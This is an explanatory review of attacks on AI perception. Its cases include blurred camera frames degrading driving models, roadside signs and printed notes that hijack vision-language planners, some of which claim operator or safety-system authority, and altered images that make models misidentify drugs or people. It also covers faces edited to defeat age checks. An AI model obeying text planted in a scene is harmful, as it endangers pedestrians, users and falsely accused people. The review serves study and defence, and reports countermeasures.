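With blur in every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13. It collided 11 times, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser's score fell from 74 to 1.5. Blur this heavy would be obvious to a person, but blurring only every fourth frame was still harmful. Transfuser then completed the route with three collisions and a score of 18. One of the three must have been with a pedestrian, since the penalties multiply to 0.18 (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6). Transfuser had these collisions even though it also uses LiDAR, which the attack left alone.

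A vehicle can score low without driving dangerously. Under the strongest continuous interference, Transfuser scored 0.26 because it stopped making progress after about three metres, with no recorded offences. The scores are also erratic. Interfuser drives so cautiously that it ran out of time when it was not attacked, yet it scored a perfect 100 in three of the attacked runs. Each setting seems to have had only one run, so only the extreme results are informative.

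Sahu and colleagues also built a model that detects attacked images. It checks whether the overlapping views of three cameras agree with each other and with the previous frame. In a test on 4,450 samples from a different simulated route, it was 100% accurate, compared with 98% for the best existing method, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. But the test used the same three types of attack as the training, and the researchers did not test the model against an attacker who knew about it. They argue that such an attacker would need sound or electromagnetic signals too precise to be practical. They do not specify what the car should do after an alarm, but suggest a safe stop as one possibility.

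### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, shows that tracking can fail to filter out a perception error even without an attacker. The NTSB's reconstruction traces how the software classified her from first detection to impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
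| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

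The software used an object's earlier positions and the usual behaviour of its type to predict where it would go. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each apparently standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

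The software planned a path around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds the car could no longer steer around her. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel too late to avoid the collision.

The car had enough room to stop. At 45 mph on a dry road, the formula above gives a stopping distance of about 48 metres, and the car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted it with emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever the car drove itself. When Volvo simulated its braking with ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's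 history when the classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

The crash shows that detection rates may not reflect how dangerous an attack is, because with this software a changing label was enough to put a pedestrian at risk.

### Why not do something simpler?

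Someone who wants to make a car crash can take down a stop sign or throw something at the windscreen, which is easier than using an adversarial pattern and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Covering the sign would presumably have worked on all four cars that resisted 28 of the 30 attacks. Uber's records are consistent with this. According to the NTSB, its test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, apart from the Tempe crash. In two of them a passing pedestrian vandalised the car, and the rest were ordinary traffic collisions.

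The main reply is that crude sabotage attracts attention. Drivers notice a missing stop sign and report it, but a pattern that affects only machines could stay in place and affect every car with the same software. This would make an attack on perception more useful to someone who wants to harm many people or avoid being caught. The size of this advantage depends on how well an attack transfers from one car to another, and transfer was poor in the commercial tests.

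An attacker may also want to redirect a car rather than crash it. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a vehicle driving ahead of a simulated car to lead it along a route the attacker chose. They succeeded on 34 of 39 routes and also tried the attack on a small model car. The victim's car kept obeying traffic rules, so a passenger who did not know the city might not notice anything until it stopped in the wrong place. A missing sign could not cause this harm. However, the attacker has to stay in front of the victim the whole way, and someone who can do that could also block the road.

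## Can words placed in a scene override what a model sees?

If the model that makes a car's decisions can read, an attacker might be able to redirect the car with just a roadside sign. The model may list every pedestrian correctly and still choose a manoeuvre that endangers them.

### Why written words carry so much weight

Burbano and colleagues describe a vision-language model as having three main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a second component does the same for the user's written request, and a language model combines the two into an answer. The image encoder processes any words in the picture along with the rest of it. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that nothing in this input records who put up a sign or whether the model should obey it.

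A model can take words in a scene as evidence about the scene. In a 2021 study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, a misleading label could outweigh the object in the picture. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, traces the finding to that study. A 2022 study linked the effect to the image encoder, which doesn't cleanly separate a written word from the thing it names, so the word "cat" and a photograph of a cat push the output in the same direction.

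The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, reports that misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26% on the SCAM benchmark. Text added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting. For the patterns in earlier sections, success on image files was weak evidence of success on a street. The difference should be smaller for text, because people design lettering to stay legible at a distance and in poor light.

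Words in a scene can also act as instructions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the sensor can work perfectly during such an attack. The error occurs later, when the system treats text it has read in its surroundings as a command.

Telling the model to ignore all signs would be a poor solution because it should obey many of them. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with three driving scenes that contain the same instruction to turn. In the first, the turn avoids a roadblock, in the second, the sign is unrelated to the car's route, and in the third, the turn leads off a cliff. Because the instruction is the same each time, a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the scenes.

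### Signs that redirect drones and cars

In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues tested misleading signs on four systems. The first was a drone that had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, one empty and one crowded. The second was DriveLM, the driving system described earlier. The third was CloudTrack, which searches a drone's video for a particular police car; the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car. The fourth was a small robotic vehicle that should have stopped for an obstacle.

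The attacker could display a sign but could not touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker also knew the developer's instructions to the model and could test signs on the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documentation, but assuming the attacker knows them is still generous.

The table shows how often GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 gave the answer the attacker wanted. InternVL2.5 is a smaller open model that can run on a local computer. For the first three tasks, the signs were tested on images that had not been used to design them.

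| Task | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no attack | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign to one side | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

GPT-4o almost never made these mistakes without the attack, so the attack accounts for nearly all of them. InternVL2.5's results are harder to interpret because it gave the attacker's answer a third of the time on the driving images even with no sign present. The paper also reports a spread of about 15 points for both driving figures, so the sign may have added little.

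The robotic vehicle's results come from photographs its own camera took under varied lighting. For the runs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so they didn't test whether a harmless sign in the same place would also change the model's answer.

The headline figures also need some caution. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but the highest figure in its main results is 92.5%. For landing, UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the study, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, gives 68.1%, while the paper gives 72.75% for the images used in the design.

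An older method, SceneTAP, did worse than CHAI at redirecting vehicles. It uses a language model to choose misleading text and a natural-looking place for it, and makes a new design for each image. Against GPT-4o, SceneTAP succeeded on 77% of the tracking images but only 6% of the landing images, while CHAI succeeded on 92% and 73% of the same images. SceneTAP was designed to change a model's answers about a scene, and tracking is close to that task because the model only has to identify which car is which.

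The signs work mainly through their meaning. Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional adversarial patch on the landing task, with full access to another open model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40%. The signs' appearance also matters, but Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that the team doesn't fully understand why.

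### The danger was still in view

The landing attack also worked in a closed-loop test in which a simulated drone had to choose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but flew to the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a misleading sign. Burbano and colleagues don't report the number of runs.

According to the model's explanation, the safe roof appeared empty, but the other was preferable because it had an explicit indication of safety. A person would normally use a sign to supplement what they see, and would distrust it if the two conflicted. The model gave the sign more weight than the visible scene, and counted the absence of a sign against the roof that looked safe.

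The DriveLM example from the first section is worse because people were in the way. GPT-4o still identified the pedestrians on the crossing, but selected a left turn towards them instead of braking. A monitor that checked only the list of detected objects would not have raised an alarm.

This is a single worked example, though. The 82% success rate counts changed decisions, and Burbano and colleagues don't report how often the pedestrians stayed on the list when the decision changed.

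### Reading a note and obeying it

A sign can fail because the model doesn't detect it or because the model detects it but doesn't follow it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) distinguished these failures in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a table holding fruit, vegetables, coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. The correct move was always to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket.

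Across 1,800 trials per model, 20 different notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never produced the wrong placement, so the presence of text alone was not the cause. The robotic vehicle test lacked this comparison.

The success rate is roughly the share of trials in which the model mentions the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it complies:

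- GPT-4o: 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 0.27
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 0.29
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 0.05

GPT-4o and Gemini had similar totals for different reasons. Gemini mentioned the notes more often but complied less readily. How often a model mentioned the notes is only a rough measure of how often it noticed them, because the models wrote their explanations after stating their choice, and a model can read a note without mentioning it.

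Notes that only labelled part of the table never worked on any model. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety system worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had phrased the task. Notes meant to rewrite the sorting rule failed every time unless the operator's own command spelled out a rule, in which case they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. A clear rule gave these notes something to amend, so writing out a robot's rules carefully may not be enough to make it safe.

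Putting a banana in the wrong basket hurts nobody, so that test doesn't show whether a model would be less likely to follow text in a scene when doing so would clearly cause harm. CHAI's tests with crowded roofs suggest that GPT-4o, at least, does not reliably resist such text even then.

In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied smart glasses that describe the surroundings to their wearer, using photographs from more than 200 real places. In one scenario, a visually impaired user asks whether the way ahead is safe, and text near a staircase leads the model to leave out the stairs. This user may act on the answer and has the least chance of catching the error, since they can't see the stairs or read the text. Across 12 models, the highest attack success rates were 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones.

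### Can added text change a moral verdict?

The attacks described so far changed what a system did or advised. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested explicit moral judgments in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* They showed models a scene, asked whether the behaviour in it was morally wrong, and then checked whether the models changed their verdicts under various kinds of pressure.

The scenes came from *Moralise*, a benchmark by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025). It pairs real photographs with short texts and covers 13 moral topics, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, across personal, interpersonal and societal domains. Graduate students in machine learning and related fields collected the images online and chose the labels by majority vote. The paper calls them experts, but they don't seem to have had training in ethics. Without pressure, three OpenAI models matched the labels 88% of the time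 on average, and 16 open models 84%. Models did better when the text described the wrongdoing than when only the picture showed it.

Liu and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families, released between October 2023 and October 2025. The table gives the average flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the alteration changed the model's original verdict.

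| Alteration | Personal | Interpersonal | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the model's answer already written for it | 63.0% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| User rejects the verdict, up to five times | 59.7% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Invented background in the prompt | 40.7% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| The same background written into the image | 22.8% | 24.7% | 26.5% |
| Tick or cross added to the image | 11.6% | 12.9% | 13.0% |

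The same invented background changed far fewer verdicts when it appeared in the image than when it appeared in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that models give typed text more weight than anything they see. Some of the older models also seem to read images poorly. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 model changed 37% to 43% of its verdicts when the background was in the prompt, but only 3% to 5% when it was in the image. Any protection that comes from poor reading disappears as models improve. Text in the image flipped about 35% of verdicts for Qwen3-VL-30B, one of the newest models in the study.

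Text in the image changed verdicts about harm least often, flipping 17% of them, compared with 34% of verdicts about loyalty. This is mildly reassuring for systems whose main moral task is to avoid injuring people.

### What does a flipped verdict show?

A flipped verdict is evidence of weak moral judgment only if the alteration doesn't change the moral facts. Liu and colleagues intended this, and define moral robustness as keeping the same verdict while the moral context stays the same. But according to their appendix, they produced the invented backgrounds by asking another model for a time, place or cultural setting that would reverse the moral verdict on the scene.

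Suppose a photograph shows a woman taking a wallet from a coat in a restaurant, and added text falsely identifies the coat as hers. Anyone who believed the text would reasonably stop calling it theft. A model that does the same has made a factual error, but its moral reasoning is fine. The Cruise robotaxi made a similar error when it pulled over after its software had classified a collision as a side impact.

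Other backgrounds would not excuse what the image shows. One example in the paper is a refugee being forcibly separated from their children, with an added claim that the refugee is a thief. Accepting that as a justification would be a moral failure even if the claim were true. Text in the image flipped 23% to 27% of verdicts, and these probably include both kinds of background. The two can't be separated because the paper reports no test in which people judged the altered scenes.

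The tick and the cross are a better test because they add no facts about the scene. Their result of 12% to 13% is the clearest sign of instability in the study. However, a model could take a tick for somebody's answer to the question, and the study had no neutral symbol for comparison. The two strongest forms of pressure are the hardest to interpret. In one, the model has to continue an answer that already states the opposite verdict, and in the other, the user orders it to give a different verdict. Compliance would be a serious flaw in a judge, but it doesn't show that the model assessed the scene differently.

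Liu and colleagues also tested three remedies that need no retraining. On average, reminding the model to follow its safety policies restored 22% of the flipped verdicts, asking it to review its answer restored 38%, and having it restate the input and discard anything misleading restored 31%. In the abstract, they write that such measures can "partially restore moral stability", but in the introduction they call them largely ineffective. The introduction is more accurate, since the average flip rate was 40% and even the best remedy would leave roughly a quarter of all verdicts flipped. They don't report how many sound verdicts the remedies spoiled.

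This weak result makes sense if many flips come from models believing a false background, because reminding a model of its principles doesn't tell it that the woman's coat belongs to someone else.

### Defences that keep useful signs

The simplest defence is to remove the text. Samarakoon and colleagues covered all the writing in their photographs before the model saw them, and no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the success rate from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Having the same model check the plan in a separate step reduced the rate to 2.9% on Gemini and 4.1% on GPT-4o. None of these defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, which doesn't require reading, but the researchers acknowledge that a robot handling medicines or warehouse shelves has to read labels. They also leave attacks tailored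 to the models for future work.

Chang and colleagues gave seven models both misleading text and useful text, such as a copyright notice on a photograph or a warning that a microwave was out of order. A model counted as following the text if its plan moved closer to what the text called for than to what the user had asked for. Without a defence, GPT-5 followed 0% of the misleading text and 3.7% of the useful text, while GPT-4o followed 8% and 65%. GPT-5 would rank as the safer model on attack success rates alone, although it ignored almost all of the useful text.

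The paper's proposed defence uses three agents. One writes down any instructions in the scene, a second judges whether they should affect the task, and a third makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of the useful text and still none of the misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of following useful text rose from 45% to 100%, and its rate for misleading text fell from 5.5% to 0.7%. The paper's introduction claims that the defence preserves over 95% of useful cues. That holds for the four commercial models, but the three small open ones followed 90%, 91% and 38%.

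The judging step is essential because drawing a model's attention to a sign without checking whether the sign should be followed can make the model more likely to follow misleading text. When Chang and colleagues used only the agent that writes down the instructions, Gemini followed 36% of misleading text, up from 5.5%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 29%, up from 11.5%.

All these studies appeared by August 2026, so they don't cover later models. GPT-4o, the model with the most results here, dates from 2024.

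Another option is to authenticate signs, so that a machine obeys only those it can verify. Burbano and colleagues think this could work in a household, where the people entitled to give orders are known. They think it would not work on a public street or in a disaster area, where a car may need to follow a handwritten sign held up by a stranger. They conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task.

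*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* adds that a robot needs to determine what a piece of text is allowed to change, including whether it may alter a safety rule. Designers could apply this by letting signs add caution but never remove it. A drone could then reject a roof because of a warning, but no sign could make it accept a roof that looked dangerous. This rule would have stopped the landing attack as Burbano and colleagues ran it, although an attacker could still put a false warning on the safe roof and leave the drone with nowhere to land. The rule would also stop a car from following a road worker's sign that directs traffic through a red light, so designers would have to decide whether to make an exception for road workers and how the car could recognise them.

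## Can an altered image make an honest model judge the wrong thing?

An attacker can also mislead a vision-language model without putting any words in the scene, by making small changes to the pixels of an image file. These changes can make the model describe a different picture from the one its user sees. In a study presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering". The attacker makes a falsehood seem credible by passing it through a trusted model.

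### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Suppose a woman shows a model a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects and asks whether it is safe in pregnancy. An attacker has altered the file so that the model perceives a prenatal supplement, while she still sees the drug's packet. The model replies that the product is safe, which would be true of the supplement. It has broken no rule about honesty or caution, but its answer is false for the drug she asked about.

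According to Zhang and colleagues, such an attack works only if the model's answer serves the attacker's purpose and the person looking at the image notices nothing wrong. The attack also needs a model that people trust, since nobody would act on the answers of a model known for lying. Making models more honest therefore does not prevent the attack, and may make it more rewarding.

Platforms also rely on models to judge whether an image is acceptable, and in the same study altered images usually got past these content filters.

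### What total control of perception cannot achieve

To find the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, called the perception oracle. If the oracle cannot get the model to make a statement, no real attack on perception can.

The oracle can't produce some false statements. Suppose a user asks a model with access to current news who died today, and an attacker wants it to answer "Elon Musk." No picture makes that the honest answer, because a portrait of Musk isn't evidence that he is dead and the news doesn't report his death. Grok rejected the story when the researchers tried this.

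An attacker who also controls the question can get around this. For example, the user might see a headline about a billionaire's death while the model perceives only a portrait of Musk. If the question is "Who is this?", the model correctly names Musk, and the user takes the answer as confirmation that he has died.

A model is most vulnerable to an altered image when that image is its only evidence. It can check in other sources whether a famous person has died. But if it has mistaken one drug for another, looking up the drug it thinks it sees won't reveal the mistake.

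### Tests on six models

Zhang and colleagues ran seven case studies using black-box attacks, covering conspiracy theories, dangerous advice, mistaken identity, shopping advice and three ways of evading content filters. In one shopping test, all six models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, then switched to the cheaper watch after the researchers altered its picture to resemble a Rolex.

The table shows three of the other tests. In the first, each model judged eight photographs of historical events five times. In the second, the researchers altered photographs of ten celebrities so that each would pass for each of the other nine, which gave 90 images. In the third, each model answered five times about a single picture of the acne drug.

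| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Celebrity identified as the one the attacker chose | Acne drug called safe in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22% | No, warned correctly |
| Grok 4.2 | 98% | 54% | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | Not tested | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 36% | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 49% | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38% | Not tested | 5 of 5 |

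The Gemini model was Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the other two tests. The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude out of the celebrity test because both generally refuse to identify people in pictures. In the first section's range of 22% to 100%, the lowest figure comes from this test and the highest from a content-filter test.

Some of the photographs showed the September 11 attacks and the selection of Jews at Auschwitz, so calling them fake amounts to denying well-documented atrocities. But these results are hard to interpret because the files really had been altered. In a separate test, the researchers showed three models an original image beside its altered version and asked which had been manipulated. All three chose correctly and pointed to visible noise, so some of the "fake" verdicts may be correct detections of tampering. Results for the unaltered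 photographs, or for photographs with an irrelevant alteration, would help settle this, but the paper reports neither.

### A dangerous drug and a false arrest

The acne drug was Roaccutane, which can cause severe birth defects. Five of the six models called it safe every time, and only Gemini recognised it and warned the user. The repeated answers show that the models were consistent, but they all concern one picture, so we can't conclude that the attack would work on most drugs. The researchers also had to alter this picture much more visibly than they would an ordinary photograph, because the models could read the name on the packet.

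An altered image can also make a model warn against something safe. Grok mistook Tylenol for Roaccutane and warned that the painkiller, which Zhang and colleagues describe as safe in pregnancy, could severely harm the baby. In two other examples, Grok approved a deadly death cap mushroom and a pufferfish as food.

All these attacks require the attacker to control the image file. A pregnant woman who photographs her own packet is not exposed to them, but one who asks about a picture from an online seller or a social media post could be.

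In another case study, the attack wronged someone other than the user. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an arrest for drug dealing so that models would see Elon Musk in it, then asked who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk all five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick named neither Musk nor the person arrested, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone.

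GPT-5.4 and Claude stopped refusing when the researchers repeated the test with an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, which gave his name in the text. Both named Musk in every attempt, as did all the other models except Llama. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two had refused before because the earlier article presented its subject as a drug dealer.

A misidentification can also affect later tasks. The researchers gave Grok an unaltered picture of Musk and an altered one of the serial killer Ted Bundy, and asked for an image of police arresting the guiltier man. Grok no longer recognised Bundy and produced an image of Musk under arrest.

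Making a model mistake someone for a chosen person is harder than hiding who they are. In the celebrity test, the models failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of images, but named the person the attacker chose in only 22% to 54%. Falsely accusing a particular person requires the second result. It also requires a face the model can already recognise, so private individuals are presumably harder to accuse this way.

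### Is safety training really irrelevant?

Zhang and colleagues are mostly right that safety training is irrelevant to these attacks, but their results suggest that it can limit the damage. When GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to say who had been arrested for drug dealing, the refusal protected Musk regardless of what the models perceived.

Training could also encourage models to describe what they see before giving a verdict. When Grok explained its warning about Tylenol at length, it mentioned Roaccutane, so an attentive user could have noticed that it had the wrong drug. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues suggest that models should explain their reasoning. This would help only users who read the explanation and can compare it with the picture.

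### Why misperception transfers better than jailbreaks

An image can also carry a jailbreak, but such images often fail on models they weren't made for. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Their images always worked on the models they were designed for but had little or no effect on others, even when the researchers designed one image against eight models at once. The partial exceptions were models nearly identical to the ones targeted.

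Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing a model's input from its internal representation, the numbers it converts the input into. Two models can give the same answers while representing the world differently. A change to the input then affects both equally, but a change designed for one model's representation may mean nothing in the other's.

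They prove this for a simple case. Write a network's output as *w* · φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its representation of the input *x* and *w* is a list of weights. A second network computes the same outputs, but its representation is a rotated version of the first. If an attacker adds δ to the representation, the outputs change by

first network: *w* · δ, second network: *w* · *Q*δ,

where *Q* is the rotation. If the rotation is random and δ is the most damaging change for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to help as to harm. Its average size, as a share of the effect on the first, is about √(2/π*H*), where *H* is the number of values in the representation. For *H* = 4,096, a common size in language models, that is about 1.2%.

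In many vision-language models, an adapter converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Each model learns its own adapter, and Gupta and colleagues found that no two of the models they compared represented images similarly after this step. An image jailbreak therefore behaves like a change to a representation specific to one model. As the theory predicts, jailbreaks did transfer between models whose representations matched closely.

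One likely reason a misperception attack transfers between models, even though it also enters through the image, is that it only needs the image encoder to mistake one ordinary thing for another. Adapters differ between models, but all of them are meant to pass such content on to the language model. If the encoder represents something as a supplement, any model's adapter will pass it on as a supplement. A jailbreak needs to put the language model into a state that ordinary pictures don't produce, which probably depends much more on the details of the adapter.

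Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. When they altered random noise to match the idea of Musk smoking, the result contained a figure resembling him with a cigarette, along with fragments of words. The alteration had become a faint picture of what the attacker wanted the model to perceive, and models trained on similar images would probably pick up the same traces.

This account goes beyond what Gupta and colleagues tested. Their experiments with vision-language models studied jailbreaks, not misperception, and left out models that process images and text together from the start. The researchers also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

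### Dictating the answer

An attacker with full access to a model can control its exact words by altering an image. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered images to make four open models output sentences the researchers had chosen. They tried 500 combinations of image, question and sentence on each model and succeeded about 90% of the time. Four of the five success rates reported for Phi-3 are identical to those for DeepSeek-VL, which may be a copying error.

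In another test, the researchers asked models whether an object plainly visible in a picture was there. The models wrongly said no for at most 7% of the 518 images without an attack, and for at least 97% with one. The test covered ordinary objects, but the same failure could be dangerous if someone asked whether there was a person in the road.

This study, presented at NeurIPS 2025, is weaker evidence about honest models because it shows that an attacker can dictate a sentence, but not that the model perceived a scene in which the sentence would be true. Wang and colleagues also concede that their attack transfers poorly between model designs, which limits its use against commercial products. Attackers with full access can also cause genuine misperception. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports an attack through a model's image encoder that made the model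 describe a military tank as an ambulance.

### Later tests and failed transfers

Misperception attacks don't transfer equally well to every commercial model. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 94% to 95% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. The same attack succeeded 29% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

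Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tried that attack on newer models. It succeeded 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on Claude 4.6. The rate for OpenAI's models was lower than in Li and colleagues' study. Those models may have become more resistant, but stricter scoring probably explains part of the drop. Both studies had a language model rate how closely the target's answer matched the image the attacker wanted it to see. Li and colleagues counted a score above 0.3 as a success, while Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5. The success rate on Claude rose despite the stricter threshold, so newer models are not always safer.

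Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates from 62% to 86%. When they halved the strength of the alterations, the average success rate on six of these models fell from 81% to 48%. The attack also lowered the six models' average accuracy on specific questions about images from 61% to 16%.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 was fooled 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning. Li and colleagues found much the same with earlier reasoning models, and suggest that these models reason only in text, after the image has misled them. Better image encoders look more promising, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports substantial gains from them.

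More recent examples come from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one, all three models described elephants when shown a picture of a pizza. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

### Would anyone be taken in?

Zhang and colleagues chose the pictures for their case studies by hand, which makes it hard to know how typical the results are. They reply that they also report rates over many pairs of images. Nie and colleagues address the objection better because they used 1,000 source images and chose the target images at random. But those images showed everyday scenes, so the high success rates don't show how often an attacker could make a dangerous drug look safe.

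An attacker can also try several pictures and publish only one that works. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, the lowest rate in the celebrity test, ten attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, because similar pictures may fail for the same reason. Even so, a model that resists most attempts may offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

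Zhang and colleagues therefore call their success rates strict lower bounds. The rates are reasonable lower bounds on how often a persistent attacker could fool the model, but not on how often people would be harmed. Their own definition also requires that the person looking at the image notice nothing wrong, which they did not test on users. They admit that some alterations are visible, especially at high resolution. They also did not measure how many people would believe the answers or act on them.

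Users can often check the model's answer. The woman who asks about Roaccutane can read the name on the packet and look it up, unless she has poor sight or doesn't know the language. In the test with the arrest article, the model read the headline and found the right name when asked what the article said about the person. Checking with another image tool is less reliable. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered picture of Donald Trump.

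These checks protect the person asking the question more than they protect someone falsely linked to a crime, who may never see the conversation and has to rely on strangers to doubt the model's answer.

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no reply.

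## How easily is a child taken for an adult?

Many websites and apps now use software that estimates a user's age from a picture of their face. This software may be easier to fool than the systems described so far. The earlier attacks needed a specially designed pattern, a misleading sign or an altered image file, but children can change how they look without knowing anything about the model. If the software mistakes a twelve-year-old for an adult, she may see pornography or end up in a chat with adult strangers. The same mistake can hurt a child who has not tried to fool anyone, if a government uses the software to help decide who is entitled to protection as a child.

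### From a face to a decision

A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes facial age estimation in three steps. A camera captures the face, software converts the image into a list of numbers, and a model trained on faces of known ages uses those numbers to estimate an age. The software doesn't check a passport or identify the person.

Some models give an age directly. Others divide their confidence among age groups, and the estimate is the average age of the groups, weighted by that confidence. Take a made-up face for which a model gives 60% to a group centred on age 6, 30% to one centred on 15 and 10% to one centred on 25. The estimate is

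0.60 × 6 + 0.30 × 15 + 0.10 × 25 = 10.6 years.

The service then compares the estimate with a threshold. If the minimum age is 13, the service keeps this child out. But if something about the face moves 15 percentage points of confidence from the youngest group to the oldest, the estimate rises to 13.45. The service then lets the child in, even though the youngest group still has the highest confidence score.

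Training rewards a model for using anything in a picture that helps predict age, including features a person can easily change. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, distinguish cues that merely correlate with age in the training pictures, as makeup might, from cues that are causally linked to age, such as facial hair. Few children can grow a beard, so a model that treats one as a sign of adulthood is making a reasonable inference, but the inference fails when a child wears a fake beard.

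Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014), in *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, found that cosmetics could confound age estimation, but they did not measure how often a child would get past an age check.

### Two tests of altered faces

In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) started with 329 photographs of people aged 10 to 21, about half of them under 18. They had an AI image editor add a beard, grey hair, makeup or wrinkles, separately and in combination, and showed the results to eight models. Five were specialised age estimators and three were general vision-language models from Google and OpenAI. The threshold for adulthood was 18.

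With the beard alone, an average of 47% of the faces that a model had judged to be under 18 passed as adult. This flip rate ranged from 28% to 69% across models. With all four changes together, the average flip rate was 69% and the estimated age rose by 7.7 years. GPT-5-Nano was the least affected model, at 59%. DEX, an older specialised model, was the most affected, at 83%, but that figure rests on only 41 faces. Teenagers aged 15 to 17 were the most likely to pass as adults because the models already placed many of them close to 18.

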